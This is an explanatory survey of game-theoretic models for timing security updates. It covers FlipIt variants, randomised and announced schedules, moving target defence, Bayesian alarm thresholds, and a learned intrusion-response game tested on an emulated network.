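The claim that defenders cannot see attacks has some support. Farhang and Grossklags cite a 2015 talk in which Microsoft's chief executive put the average time to detect a successful attack at over 200 days. In that time, a defender with a monthly schedule would make about six updates without knowing about the intruder.

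### How long a break-in takes

In FlipIt a strike succeeds instantly, which makes the last-move attacker as strong as possible. Laszka and colleagues assume instead that an attack takes a random time and fails if the defender updates before it finishes. They prove that an attacker facing a periodic defender should either strike immediately after each update or never strike, because waiting reduces the attacker's time in control without reducing the cost of the attack.

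Suppose the time a break-in takes in the running example is exponentially distributed with a mean of two weeks. In a window of *x* weeks, an attacker who starts immediately has control for *x* − 2(1 − e^(−*x*/2)) weeks on average, or about 6 weeks if updates come every 8 weeks. The attacker's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the defender's rises from −0.125 to 0.12, so even a predictable schedule is now slightly better than none. The longest interval that still drives the attacker out increases from 4 weeks to about 5.9. As a rough guide, the defender can add the average duration of an attack to the interval it would otherwise need. The gain is small if attackers need only a few days, as with some of the flaws that Microsoft patched in May 2026.

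### Announcing the schedule

*Mitigating Covert Compromises*, by Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags, extends the model to any distribution of attack times. Both papers also include untargeted attackers, such as criminals who recruit computers into botnets (networks of hijacked machines). These attackers, like the automated scanners that try every address, strike at a rate that one defender's schedule doesn't affect. The targeted attacker chooses a strategy against this defender. Both kinds of attacker can control a machine at the same time, and the defender's losses from the two add up.

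In the baseline example, the targeted attacker needs one unit of time on average to break in, which can be read as a month. Untargeted attacks arrive once a month on average. The defender loses 1 a month while the targeted attacker has control and 0.1 a month while an untargeted one does. An update and a targeted attack each cost 1.

If the two sides choose their strategies simultaneously, the formulas give an equilibrium in which the defender updates every 4 months and the targeted attacker attacks after each update. The defender loses about 1.08 a month, barely less than the 1.10 it would lose by never updating, and the attacker gains about 0.51. If the defender instead announces an update every 1.8 months and keeps to it, the targeted attacker would lose by attacking, so it stays away. The defender loses about 0.60 a month, nearly all of it on updates.

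The defender has to commit to this schedule, because it would otherwise be tempted to relax. Suppose an update costs 0.5 instead of 1. The defender's best reply to an active targeted attacker is to update about every 1.5 months, which is often enough to make the attacker quit. The remaining untargeted attacks cost at most 0.1 a month, too little to justify any updates, so the defender stops updating. The attacker then returns, and the cycle repeats. Laszka and colleagues prove that no equilibrium exists in this case, and they conclude that a defender should publish its schedule rather than keep it secret. When they vary the update cost in the baseline example, announcing a deterrent schedule remains the best policy until the cost reaches 1.93, after which the defender should give up.

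Laszka and colleagues also find that updating at equal intervals is the defender's best reply, which they note contradicts FlipIt's advice to randomise against an attacker who gets feedback. The advice differs because the attackers can observe different things. A last-move attacker in FlipIt learns of an update only by moving again, which lowers its payoff, so irregular dates make updates harder to predict. The attacker in Laszka and colleagues' model sees every update as it happens, so irregular dates hide nothing. Which advice applies depends on how much time and effort a particular attacker needs to check whether it still has access.

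### Partial clean-ups and leaked data

In the models so far, an update removes the attacker completely. A patch often only closes the way in, leaving any intruder who has already used it in place. Van Dijk and colleagues mention that patching a machine won't remove someone who broke in through an unknown flaw, although reinstalling its software will. They suggest a version of the game in which both sides have cheap and expensive moves.

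In Farhang and Grossklags's FlipLeakage model, the attacker starts collecting information right after an update and steadily gains control of the system until the takeover is complete. It profits along the way and keeps what it has taken even if the next update interrupts the attack. Completing the takeover may also bring a one-time gain, for example because a stolen key lets the attacker decrypt messages it recorded earlier.

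After an update in FlipLeakage, the attacker starts the next window with some fraction of the control it had reached, because it still holds a few accounts or remembers how the network works. The fraction ranges from 0, for a perfect clean-up, to 1, for a useless one. Farhang and Grossklags have no data on it, so they treat every value as equally likely and keep the fraction fixed for the whole game.

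Gradual leakage and partial clean-up both make it worse for the defender to wait. Losses begin at once, and a longer window lets the attacker build a larger foothold to carry into the next one. In one example, an attack needs about 3.3 units of time on average to succeed, an update costs 0.2, and the best interval between updates is calculated to be 0.87. That is a third shorter than the interval of about 1.3 that would be best if the same attack yielded nothing until it was complete and each update removed the attacker entirely.

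Leakage and imperfect clean-ups lower the cost at which the defender should stop updating. In FlipLeakage, the defender does best not to update at all when an update costs 1, because it cannot recover enough to cover the expense. Without leakage and with perfect clean-ups, updating would be worthwhile up to a cost of about 3.3. As attacks get faster, the defender should update more often, until at some speed it should stop updating.

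Driving the attacker out also becomes harder, because the attacker still earns something from an attack that the defender interrupts. With a two-week average attack and a cost of 4 per strike, the defender before had to update about every 5.9 weeks. Under the FlipLeakage payoffs, without the lump sum, it has to update about every 4.5 weeks, which removes most of the extra time that the defender gained when break-ins stopped being instant.

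FlipLeakage covers only scheduled updates. Its defender gets no sign of an attack and the model doesn't represent individual flaws, so nothing in it can prompt an emergency update. It therefore can't model a firm that keeps its schedule but also reacts to severe flaws, as the hybrid rule of Dey and colleagues allows.

### Several machines and a limited budget

A defender usually has too few staff to update all its machines as often as it would like. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (Zhang, Zheng and Shroff, 2015) models a defender with several independent machines of different values. The model limits how many updates the defender can make per unit of time and how many machines the attacker can work on at once. As in the models of Laszka and colleagues, the attacker sees all updates, the defender sees no attacks, and a break-in takes time.

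For each machine, the attacker's best reply to a periodic defender is again to attack immediately after an update or skip that window. An attacker with limited capacity ranks the machines by net gain per unit of effort and attacks them in that order until its capacity runs out. When the time needed for a break-in is fixed, Zhang and colleagues show that the game always has at least one equilibrium and can have several with different payoffs. In a two-machine example, the defender's payoff is about −1.02 if it divides its updates equally and between −1.13 and −1.17 if it uses them all on the first machine. Both are equilibria, so a defender in the worse one cannot improve its payoff by changing only its own strategy.

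The defender does better by announcing its allocation first. Finding the best announcement is hard because changing the protection of one machine can send the attacker to another. Zhang and colleagues provide an algorithm that comes as close to the best allocation as the user wants, though getting closer takes more computation.

One example has five machines, worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 per unit of time. A break-in takes 2 units of time, and each attack or update costs 1. To make attacks unprofitable, the defender must update the most valuable machine every 2.2 units and the least valuable every 3. Protecting all five takes about 2.06 updates per unit of time, but the defender can make only 0.5, barely enough for the most valuable machine. Against an attacker with little capacity, the defender should still spread its updates across all five, updating the more valuable ones more often. As the attacker's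 capacity grows, the defender should abandon the least valuable machines and concentrate on the others.

Extra capacity can lower the attacker's payoff. This happens in one type of equilibrium, where the defender has unused budget and responds to the extra capacity by updating both machines more often.

Zhang and colleagues assume that losing one machine doesn't endanger the others. In FlipThem, by contrast, the attacker takes over the whole system by controlling every machine in one version of the game, or any single machine in the other. A network where one compromised laptop gives access to everything is closer to the second version, so abandoning its cheapest machine would be a serious mistake.

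### When the costs are uncertain

All these thresholds depend on the attacker's costs, which the models assume both players know. Zhang and colleagues suggest that players could learn these costs from past data and knowledge of the field. A defender may be able to estimate the staff time and downtime an update requires, but it has much less information about what a break-in costs an attacker it has never observed.

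The cost of an attack and its chance of success typically vary over time, according to *Games of timing for security in dynamic environments* (Johnson, Laszka and Grossklags, 2015). The value of the prize can also vary. *Time-Dependent Strategies in Games of Timing* (Merlevede, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) analyses a resource that loses value at a constant rate. It studies players who space their moves so that an equal amount of value is at stake between consecutive moves. The intervals then grow longer, and each player makes only a finite number of moves.

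*BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds an insider to periodic FlipIt. The insider may be malicious, careless or paid by the attacker, and the defender knows only the probability of each. The insider takes or leaks some fraction of what the defender controls. If that fraction is a fifth, each week of control is worth 0.8 to the defender instead of 1, which has the same effect on its choices as raising the cost of an update from 1 to 1.25. Other researchers have built versions in which the defender learns from experience.

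Even slightly overestimating the attacker's cost can greatly reduce the defender's payoff. In the basic game with an attacker who knows the dates, a defender who believes that a strike costs 4 will update slightly more often than every four weeks, expecting a payoff of 0.75. If a strike really costs 3, the attacker strikes after every update and gains 0.25, while the defender gets −0.25. Underestimating the cost does much less harm. If the defender updates slightly more often than every three weeks when a strike really costs 4, its payoff is 0.67 instead of 0.75. A defender who is unsure of the attacker's cost should therefore choose a shorter interval than its best estimate implies.

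## Making update times unpredictable

A fixed schedule fails against a last-move attacker because the attacker can predict every later update after observing one. The defender can prevent this by randomizing the length of each gap between updates, but some gaps will then be much longer than the defender would like.

### Gaps that give nothing away

Suppose the defender draws each gap from an exponential distribution with a mean of 8 weeks. The chance that a gap lasts longer than *t* weeks is e^(−*t*/8). If *s* weeks have already passed since the last update, the chance of waiting at least another *t* weeks is

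e^(−(*s* + *t*)/8) / e^(−*s*/8) = e^(−*t*/8)

which doesn't depend on *s*. Mathematicians call such a distribution memoryless. A firm could come close to it by rolling an eight-sided die every Monday and updating only on a one. The odds for next Monday are the same whether the last update was a week ago or three months ago.

With other random gaps, knowing when the last update happened usually helps an attacker predict the next one. If the defender chooses each gap uniformly at random between 4 and 12 weeks, an attacker who learns that the last update was a week ago knows that the next one is at least three weeks away.

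Van Dijk and colleagues use the memoryless property to prove that a last-move attacker gains nothing from its extra information. After every strike, the attacker controls the resource and the probabilities for when the defender will next move are the same, so the same waiting time is always best. The attacker therefore strikes at equal intervals, just as it would if it knew only the defender's average rate.

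### The attacker's best interval

Let λ be the defender's average number of updates per week, and let the attacker strike every *a* weeks. The chance that the attacker still has control *t* weeks after a strike is e^(−λ*t*). Adding this up over the interval gives (1 − e^(−λ*a*))/λ weeks of control per strike, so the attacker's payoff is

((1 − e^(−λ*a*))/λ − *k*_A) / *a*

Setting the slope to zero gives the condition for the best interval:

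e^(−λ*a*)(1 + λ*a*) = 1 − λ*k*_A

In the running example, an update costs the defender 1, a strike costs the attacker 4, and λ is 1/8. The right-hand side is then 1/2, which requires λ*a* ≈ 1.68, so the attacker strikes about every 13.4 weeks. Each strike gives it about 6.5 weeks of control on average, so it has control 48% of the time. Its payoff is 0.19, down from 0.5 against a fixed eight-week schedule whose dates it knows. The defender has control 52% of the time and pays 0.125 a week for updates, so its payoff rises from −0.125 under the fixed schedule to about 0.39.

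At the best interval between strikes, the chance that the attacker still has control just before its next strike equals its long-run average payoff, which is 0.19 in both cases. Waiting another day earns more than that average until the chance falls to 0.19, after which the attacker does better to strike again. Nearly one strike in five therefore hits a system that the attacker already controls.

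### How much randomness is worth

The table compares exponential gaps with a fixed schedule of the same average length, against a last-move attacker.

| Average gap | Attacker strikes every (random gaps) | Attacker's share of control (random gaps) | Defender's payoff, random gaps | Defender's payoff, fixed gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 14.3 weeks | 58% | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| 8 weeks | 13.4 weeks | 48% | 0.39 | −0.13 |
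| 6 weeks | 13.7 weeks | 39% | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| 5 weeks | 15.0 weeks | 32% | 0.48 | −0.20 |
| just under 4 weeks | never | 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 weeks | never | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the random gaps between updates average 4 weeks or less, a strike gives the attacker at most 4 weeks of control on average, no matter how long it waits to strike. That is too little to make attacking worthwhile, so the attacker gives up, and the defender gets the same payoff as it would from equally frequent updates on a fixed schedule.

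Random update times do protect the defender against misjudging the attacker's cost of striking. If a strike really costs 3, a defender who updates at fixed intervals of just under 4 weeks gets −0.25 instead of 0.75. With random gaps of the same average length, the attacker returns but strikes only about every 11 weeks, and the defender still gets about 0.40.

Randomness matters most when update costs are high. Suppose an update costs the defender 4, the same as a strike costs the attacker. Updating fast enough to drive out the attacker would then cost as much as the defender gains from having control, leaving a payoff of zero. With random gaps, the defender does best by updating about every 31 weeks on average, and the attacker responds by striking about every 19 weeks. The attacker has control about three-quarters of the time, but the defender still has a payoff of 0.13. Van Dijk and colleagues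 show that a defender using exponentially distributed gaps should drive the attacker out if an update costs less than about 85% of what a strike costs, and should otherwise update more slowly and accept some losses.

Random gaps are inefficient if the attacker can't learn the dates. With exponential gaps averaging 8 weeks, a strike at a random moment yields 8 weeks of control on average, twice as much as with a fixed 8-week schedule. A fixed interval of just under 8 weeks keeps such an attacker out and gives the defender a payoff of 0.87. The defender should switch from that schedule to random gaps only if it thinks the attacker has more than about a 48% chance of learning the dates.

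### A guaranteed wait before the random part

When the gaps between updates are exponentially distributed with a mean of 8 weeks, about one in eight is shorter than a week and about one in seven is longer than 16 weeks. The short gaps waste updates, and the long ones leave an intruder in place for months. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for FlipIt Security Game* (2020) describes a trade-off between unpredictable gaps, which need high variance, and efficient spacing, which needs low variance.

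Van Dijk and colleagues tried a compromise called the delayed exponential, in which the defender waits a fixed time after each update, then an exponentially distributed time. In the running example, the best version they found has a fixed wait of 4.8 weeks and a random wait averaging 2.2 weeks, so updates come about every 7 weeks. The attacker gets nothing, and the defender's payoff is about 0.86, compared with 0.75 for the best purely exponential strategy.

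The attacker knows that it is safe for 4.8 weeks after each update. But it learns about an update only by striking, and by then some of the safe period has usually passed. A strike at a random moment yields about 3.9 weeks of control, slightly less than the cost of the strike.

| Cost of a strike ÷ cost of an update | Defender's payoff, exponential | Defender's payoff, delayed exponential |
|---|---|---|
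| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

These results come from simulation, although Van Dijk and colleagues proved the form of the attacker's best reply. If the attacker learns from a strike that the fixed wait is still running, it lets that wait run out and then waits a set time before striking again. Otherwise it waits only the set time. They had no formula for the set time or the payoffs, so they searched a grid of waits and rates, averaging ten runs of 100,000 time units for each combination. The delayed version did better at every cost ratio they tried, by 15% to 140%. They left open whether another distribution would do even better.

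### Attackers who notice updates on their own

An attacker who keeps watching a system may notice an update without attacking. In *Stealthy Attacks with Insider Information*, by Feng, Zheng and colleagues, the attacker learns of each update after a random delay, for instance when a stolen password stops working. If the defender updates at a fixed interval, the attacker soon works out that interval, even after missing many updates. Suppose the attacker notices updates at weeks 0, 24 and 64. The differences are 24 and 40, and the interval must divide both, so it must divide 8. Feng and colleagues therefore have the defender draw the gaps between updates from an exponential distribution.

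How much random timing helps depends on how long the attacker takes to notice an update. Suppose gaps between updates average 8 weeks and the attacker notices an update after 2 weeks on average. Because the gaps are memoryless, an attacker that breaks in at once can expect 8 more weeks of control, twice what the strike costs. It therefore strikes whenever it notices an update before the next one, and it has control 80% of the time. The defender's payoff is only about 0.08. As the delay shrinks to nothing, the payoff falls to −0.125, the same as with a fixed schedule whose dates the attacker knows.

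In Laszka and colleagues' model, the delay is zero, but break-ins take time. They prove that the defender's best reply is a fixed interval. Given how the attacker behaves, the defender's average loss is lowest at exactly one interval length, so mixing in other lengths can only raise it. They note that this supports the common practice of renewing passwords and keys periodically.

Insiders can shorten the delay by telling the attacker about updates. Feng and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which 28% of electronic crime events involved known or suspected insiders. They advise defenders who are unsure whether they have an insider to update slightly more often.

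### Changing the system as well as the date

A defender can also make an attacker's knowledge go out of date by changing features of the system itself, such as its network addresses, operating system or programming language. This is called moving target defence. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) counts 28 game-theoretic studies of it, including some on decoy machines. In the usual model, the attacker knows how likely the defender is to use each configuration but not which one is running now.

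Earlier models mostly chose the next configuration and took the time between switches as given. Li and Zheng (2019), in *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense*, choose both. Their attacker sees each switch as it happens and guesses the new configuration. It gains control only if the guess is right and the break-in finishes before the next switch. For each configuration *i*, the defender commits in advance to the probability *p*_ij of moving next to configuration *j* and to the length τ_i of the coming period. Let *w*_ij be the average time an attacker would hold configuration *j* during that period, and *m*_ij the cost of the switch. The attacker makes the most profitable guess, so the defender's expected cost for the period is

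max_j (*p*_ij *w*_ij) + Σ_j *p*_ij *m*_ij

The defender minimises its long-run cost per unit of time. Suppose an attacker who guesses correctly would hold one configuration for 6 weeks and another for 3, and that switching costs are equal. If the defender uses each half the time, the attacker always guesses the first and gets 3 weeks on average. Using the first a third of the time and the second two-thirds reduces this to 2 weeks, whichever the attacker guesses.

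Li and Zheng treat this as a semi-Markov decision process, in which each decision affects the next and periods can differ in length. They convert it into a standard problem with equal steps and solve it by value iteration, which starts with a guess at the long-run cost of being in each configuration and improves the guess by solving the one-period problem repeatedly. They try period lengths on a grid. For each length, the best strategy gives the minimum allowed probability to configurations that are too expensive to move to, and gives the others probabilities that leave the attacker indifferent between them, as in the example.

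In simulations with 5 to 30 configurations, Li and Zheng compared their method with two simpler rules, each using its best fixed period. One picks the next configuration uniformly at random, and the other sets the probabilities only to make the attacker indifferent. Their method had a lower cost than both, and the gap widened with more configurations, longer break-ins and more varied switching costs. When switching costs were similar, the second rule did almost as well. They plot the gains but don't give percentages.

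In *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, Li, Shen and Zheng (2020) add several types of attacker, in proportions the defender knows, and let the defender rule out some switches. They call the model a Markov Stackelberg game because the defender announces a policy that depends on the current configuration. Each step of value iteration requires solving a harder optimisation problem, because each type of attacker chooses its own best method.

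They tested it on a web application that could run PHP or Python with either MySQL or PostgreSQL, and based the losses on severity scores in the US National Vulnerability Database for 2013 to 2016. They compared it with a uniform random choice and an earlier game model whose probabilities don't depend on the current configuration. When switches came at fixed intervals and break-ins were instant, the new model had substantially lower costs than both baselines, especially when switching costs were high. When the timing of switches could also be optimized, costs fell for all three, but they fell more for the baselines, which narrowed the gap.

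The choice of timing also had less effect than the model's name suggests. Once Li and colleagues raised the weight on switching costs above a fairly low level, all three methods chose the longest period allowed. At a higher weight, the best policy was to move to Python with PostgreSQL and stay there, refreshing that configuration at regular intervals, which returned the defender to scheduled updates.

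The break-in times are less realistic than the losses because Li and colleagues derived them from scores for how easy a flaw is to exploit, rather than from measured attacks. They also took the switching costs from an earlier illustrative example. The results show how the policy responds to costs, but not how much a firm would save.

In both models the attacker knows when each period will end, and only the configuration is secret. *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* (2026) notes that an attacker who knows a fixed rotation and its starting point can tell which configuration is active, even if the configurations look almost identical from outside. It recommends combining similar-looking configurations with random switching.

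Predictable timing can still work if the changes are fast enough. *MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) tested periodic changes to traffic paths in a small business-style network. At the shortest intervals, attacks succeeded only 4% to 20% of the time and took 160 to 311 seconds to complete. But frequent changes can slow a system down, so *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (Datar and Dujardin, 2025) treats the choice of frequency as a trade-off between performance and security.

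### Whether to keep the dates secret

The case for keeping update times secret is strongest when an attacker can exploit a known date but has trouble observing an update. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, applies FlipIt to the common rule that staff must change their passwords every 90 days. It estimates that a reset costs $17 (based on help-desk calls), a stolen email password sells for $4 to $30, and control of an account is worth $2 a day. Against an attacker who learns the dates, the 90-day rule protects nothing and costs the firm about $0.19 a day per account.

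With exponentially distributed gaps between resets, if a stolen password costs $10, the firm should reset every 116 days on average, which gives it $0.14 a day and the attacker $1.46. If a stolen password costs $30, the firm should reset every 15 days on average, which drives the attacker out and gives the firm $0.87 a day. Randomness gives a slow policy a small gain, but the firm gains much more by resetting often enough to deter the attacker. Few employees would welcome a new password every two weeks, and Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that the price of a help-desk call reflects this burden only indirectly.

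They also calculate how much a company saves by hiding the dates of regular updates. In their example, a company has 10,000 cryptographic keys, and replacing one costs $1. An attack costs the attacker $10,000, and each stolen key is worth $4 a year to them. If the attacker can learn the dates, the company has to replace every key at least every three months to deter an attack. If the attacker can't, every six months is enough. Keeping the dates secret saves the company $2 per key, or $20,000 in total, each year. Bowers and colleagues suggest that firms avoid recording when they cleaned a system, since an intruder could read the log.

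Patch dates are harder to keep secret than the dates of password changes. Administrators need to know them in advance to arrange testing and staff cover, and users need warning of interruptions. A vendor with thousands of customers can't tell them all a date and hide it from attackers. Releasing a patch also reveals the flaw it fixes, so a customer who delays installation to be unpredictable remains exposed to a known flaw.

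Even if vendors keep a public release calendar, each customer can randomise its installation date, but this gives little protection if the range of dates is narrow. Suppose a vendor releases a patch every four weeks, the customer installs it on a random day in the following week, and installation removes any intruder. An attacker who strikes at the end of that week will have control for 24.5 days out of 28 on average, only 3.5 days less than if it knew the exact date. The random delay also leaves each newly published flaw open for an extra 3.5 days on average. Spreading installation over all four weeks would hide the date better but leave each published flaw open for two weeks on average.

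A better reply is to separate patches from clean-ups. The defender can install patches as soon as testing allows, even if the dates are predictable. In between, it can change passwords or rebuild machines at random times to remove intruders who got in some other way. Unlike a patch, a clean-up doesn't have to wait for a vendor or reveal a flaw. It can cause little disruption, since Bowers and colleagues say that restoring a virtual machine takes only a couple of minutes. Clean-ups are also the part of the defender's work that FlipIt describes best.

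A manager can draw the random update dates months ahead and tell only the staff who have to prepare, so they aren't caught by surprise. If an insider leaks the dates or an intruder finds them in someone's calendar, the schedule protects no better than a fixed one. The defender can still safely publish its average update rate, because the calculations above already assume that the attacker knows it.

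## When a defender should act on an alarm

A defender who cleans up machines at random times does so whether or not anyone has broken in. An alarm gives the defender a reason to act at a particular moment, but it may be false, unlike the published patches that trigger updates under Dey and colleagues' severity rules. The defender must decide how much evidence justifies the disruption of an emergency update.

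### Why most alarms are false

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how common attacks are. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a network where ordinary client traffic sets off a high-priority alert 5% of the time and attack traffic does so 30% of the time. Suppose that one period in 1,000 contains an attack. Out of 100,000 periods, the 100 with attacks produce 30 high-priority alerts and the other 99,900 produce 4,995, so only about one alert in 168 is real. Even if the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 0.1%, there would still be about 100 false alarms for every 30 real ones.

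Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the alert = odds before × (chance of the alert during an attack ÷ chance of the alert without one)

A high-priority alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 30/5 = 6. On the same network, a medium-priority alert multiplies them by 3, and a period without an alert multiplies them by 0.47. The table starts from odds of 1 to 999 and shows the defender's belief, its estimate of the probability that an attack is under way.

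| High-priority alerts in a row | Defender's belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 5 | 89% |

One quiet period after the fourth alert would reduce the belief to 38%. The calculation treats the alerts as independent. If the same faulty backup job sets off the same alert every night, five alerts are hardly better evidence than one.

An attack can also begin between two readings, so the defender has to slightly raise its belief that an attack is under way before using each new reading. If an attacker starts in one period out of every 1,000, the belief levels off at about 0.09% instead of falling to zero, however long the network stays quiet.

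### Acting now or waiting for more evidence

In the small patching game, the firm lost 2 by patching and 10 by letting an attacker in, so it did best to patch when the probability of an attack was above 20%. With the alerts in the table, the firm would wait after the third alert and patch after the fourth.

But the firm can also wait for another reading. Suppose its belief is 25%, and waiting one more period adds a loss of 1 if the attack is real. Waiting therefore costs 0.25 on average. If the next reading is a high- or medium-priority alert, which happens 26% of the time, the belief rises to at least 50% and the firm patches, for a loss of 2. If the reading is quiet, the belief falls to 14% and the firm does nothing, for an average loss of 1.36. Altogether, waiting costs

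0.25 + 0.2625 × 2 + 0.7375 × 1.36 ≈ 1.78

which is less than the 2 it costs to patch at once. The chance to take one more reading raises the level at which the firm should patch from 20% to about 29%. If a period of delay during a real attack cost 4 instead of 1, the extra reading would not be worth having, and the level would stay at 20%.

Deciding when to act on an alarm is an optimal stopping problem. Evidence arrives over time, and the defender chooses when to stop waiting and take a costly step. The problem is harder when the attacker is also choosing when to act.

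### The intrusion game

Hammar and Stadler model the defender and the attacker as each facing a stopping problem, a choice of when to act. They introduced the game in *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) and developed it in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023).

Each step of the game lasts 30 seconds. The defender can't see whether an intrusion is under way. It sees only a weighted count of alerts from Snort, a widely used program that checks network traffic against a list of rules. The attacker sees everything the defender sees, as well as the defender's past actions and the true state, so it can work out the defender's belief at every step. Few real attackers know this much, but a defence that works against such an attacker should also work against a less informed one.

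The attacker makes two decisions: when to start the intrusion and when to end it. In between, it runs commands chosen at random from a fixed list. The defender has seven responses, which it must use in order:

- **First:** revoke user certificates and recover accounts that the attacker may have taken over.
- **Second:** update the firewall to block the addresses that Snort has flagged.
- **Third to sixth:** drop traffic that sets off alerts, one priority level at a time.
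- **Seventh:** block all traffic from outside, which cuts off the attacker and every client.

The firewall changes count as emergency patches. Each response raises the chance that the intrusion fails at any given step, which is 1 in 14 when all seven responses remain and 1 in 2 when one remains.

The defender's payoff for each step depends on the number of responses left, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

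| | No intrusion | Intrusion under way |
|---|---|---|
| Defender waits | 0 | −1 |
| Defender responds, seven left | −0.29 | 2.86 |
| Defender responds, one left | −2 | 20 |

The game ends when the intrusion fails, the attacker leaves or the defender blocks all traffic. If the attacker leaves, neither side gains or loses anything in that step.

These payoffs favour an early response. Counting only the current step, the defender gains by responding once its belief exceeds 2/(22 + *l*), where *l* is the number of responses left. This threshold is 6.9% for the first response and 8.7% for the last. The best strategy must also account for having one fewer response available later.

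### Why the best response is a threshold

Hammar and Stadler prove that, for any attacker strategy, the defender has a best response that is a threshold strategy, in which it acts when its belief reaches a set level. The threshold depends on how many responses the defender has left, and it stays the same or rises as they run out. The defender therefore needs at least as much evidence to cut off every client as to revoke a few certificates.

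The reason is easiest to see with a single server that the defender can restore at any time, a case for which Hammar and colleagues give a short proof. On a graph of expected cost against the defender's belief that there is an intrusion, responding at once gives a straight line, because its expected cost is an average of the costs with and without an intrusion, weighted by that belief. The defender's lowest possible expected cost is never above this line, since responding at once is always an option. It is also a concave curve, because at each belief it equals the lowest of many straight lines, one for each plan the defender could follow.

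Suppose that responding at once is best at beliefs of 40% and 80%. The curve then touches the line at both points. Between them, the curve can't fall below the line because it is concave, and it can't rise above the line either, so it must lie on the line. Responding at once is therefore also best at every belief in between. It is best at 100% too, because an intrusion keeps causing losses until the defender acts. So the defender should respond at every belief from some threshold up to 100%.

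Hammar and Stadler's theorem for several responses also requires that a higher alert count be stronger evidence of an intrusion. They checked this condition with alerts from 23,000 steps on a test network, and almost all the pairs of alert counts they compared met it.

The attacker's best response also has thresholds, provided the defender becomes more likely to act as its belief rises. An attacker outside the system waits if the defender's chance of acting is above one level and starts an attack if it is below. An attacker inside leaves if that chance is above another level.

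In equilibrium, both players generally have to randomise. If the attacker knew the defender's exact threshold and could track the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way, it would know when the next response was coming. The exception is a defender whose belief rises above zero only during a real intrusion. This defender can respond as soon as its belief rises without ever being wrong, and the attacker does best never to start an intrusion.

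### Learning the thresholds

Calculating an equilibrium exactly is impractical for most games of this kind. Hammar and Stadler approximate it with an algorithm called Threshold Fictitious Self-Play. In ordinary fictitious play, each player repeatedly works out a best response to the mixture of strategies its opponent has used so far. Threshold Fictitious Self-Play searches only for thresholds, so it has to find just seven numbers for the defender and 14 for the attacker. It works as follows:

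1. Give both players random thresholds.
2. To improve the defender's thresholds, raise some and lower others by small random amounts, then simulate games against the attacker's current strategy. Reverse all the changes and simulate again. Move the thresholds towards whichever version did better, and repeat 50 times.
3. Do the same for the attacker, against the defender's current strategy.
4. Add the new thresholds to each player's collection. Each player's strategy is now to pick one set at random from its collection.
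5. Estimate how much the two players could gain in total by switching to a best response. If the total is more than a small tolerance, return to step 2.

The total in step 5 is called exploitability, and it is zero at a Nash equilibrium. The thresholds are slightly smoothed so that a small change in one changes the results gradually. For example, with a threshold of 50%, the defender acts 2% of the time at a belief of 45% and 98% of the time at a belief of 55%.

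### Simulated and emulated tests

Hammar and Stadler built a working copy of a company network, with 31 devices such as web servers and databases, and software that imitated clients and attackers. They used alerts from the copy to build a faster simulation, trained both players in the simulation for 500 rounds, and tested the strategies in both systems. They made four training runs of about five hours each. The strategies settled after about 100 rounds and had low exploitability in both systems.

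The learned defender was compared with one that responded to any alert, one that responded once Snort had dropped 100 packets, and an ideal defender that knew when the intrusion began.

| Defender | Average intrusion | Client traffic blocked | Attack traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds | 2 steps | slightly more than Snort | most |
| Snort rule | 3 steps | least | less than learned |
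| Any alert | close to 0 | most | least |

The defender that responded to any alert had the shortest intrusions only because it tended to use up all its responses before an intrusion began. This is probably also why it blocked so little attack traffic. Intrusions lasted about 60 seconds on average with the learned defender, compared with about 90 with the Snort rule, but the learned defender blocked slightly more client traffic.

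More importantly, the two fixed rules did worse during training as the attacker learned, while the learned defender improved. Testing a fixed rule against a fixed attacker would not have shown this. Threshold Fictitious Self-Play also converged much faster than a general learning algorithm that did not assume thresholds.

In the doctoral thesis that includes this work, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, Hammar (2024) describes the result as a demonstration of optimal response on an IT infrastructure. But the infrastructure was emulated, and Hammar and Stadler did not try the strategies on a live network for safety reasons. They also trained and tested on the same network layout, and the attacker could choose only when to start and stop.

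### How an attacker adapts to a threshold

An attacker facing a threshold does best to start when the defender is unlikely to act, which is usually when the defender's belief is low. In the alert example, attack traffic multiplies the odds by about 1.76 in a typical period. Starting from a belief of 0.1%, the attacker has roughly 10 periods before the defender's belief reaches 20%. If false alarms have already raised the belief to 5%, the attacker has only about three.

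The attacker also has to decide when to leave. Each extra period brings the attacker more gain but also, on average, gives the defender more evidence. In Hammar and Stadler's game, the attacker leaves when the chance of a response becomes too high, without knowing what the next reading will be.

The third decision, which their attacker doesn't make, is how much activity to risk in each period. Suppose an attacker does half as much and sets off alerts at rates midway between those of clients and those of a full attack. Each period then multiplies the odds by only about 1.18, and the belief takes about 33 periods to reach 20%, so the attacker stays more than three times as long as it would in a full attack. A defender that looks only for bursts of alerts would miss much of this activity, so it needs to add up weak evidence over many periods.

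The attacker can also benefit from the defender's doubt. Hammar and Stadler find that the defender's expected payoff is worst when its belief that an attack is under way is around 25%, because it is then likely to be wrong whether it acts or waits. If its belief were much higher, it would respond, and the attacker would have to leave. In the single-server game of Hammar and colleagues, the defender's expected cost is highest at a belief of about 35%.

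### When the defender's model is wrong

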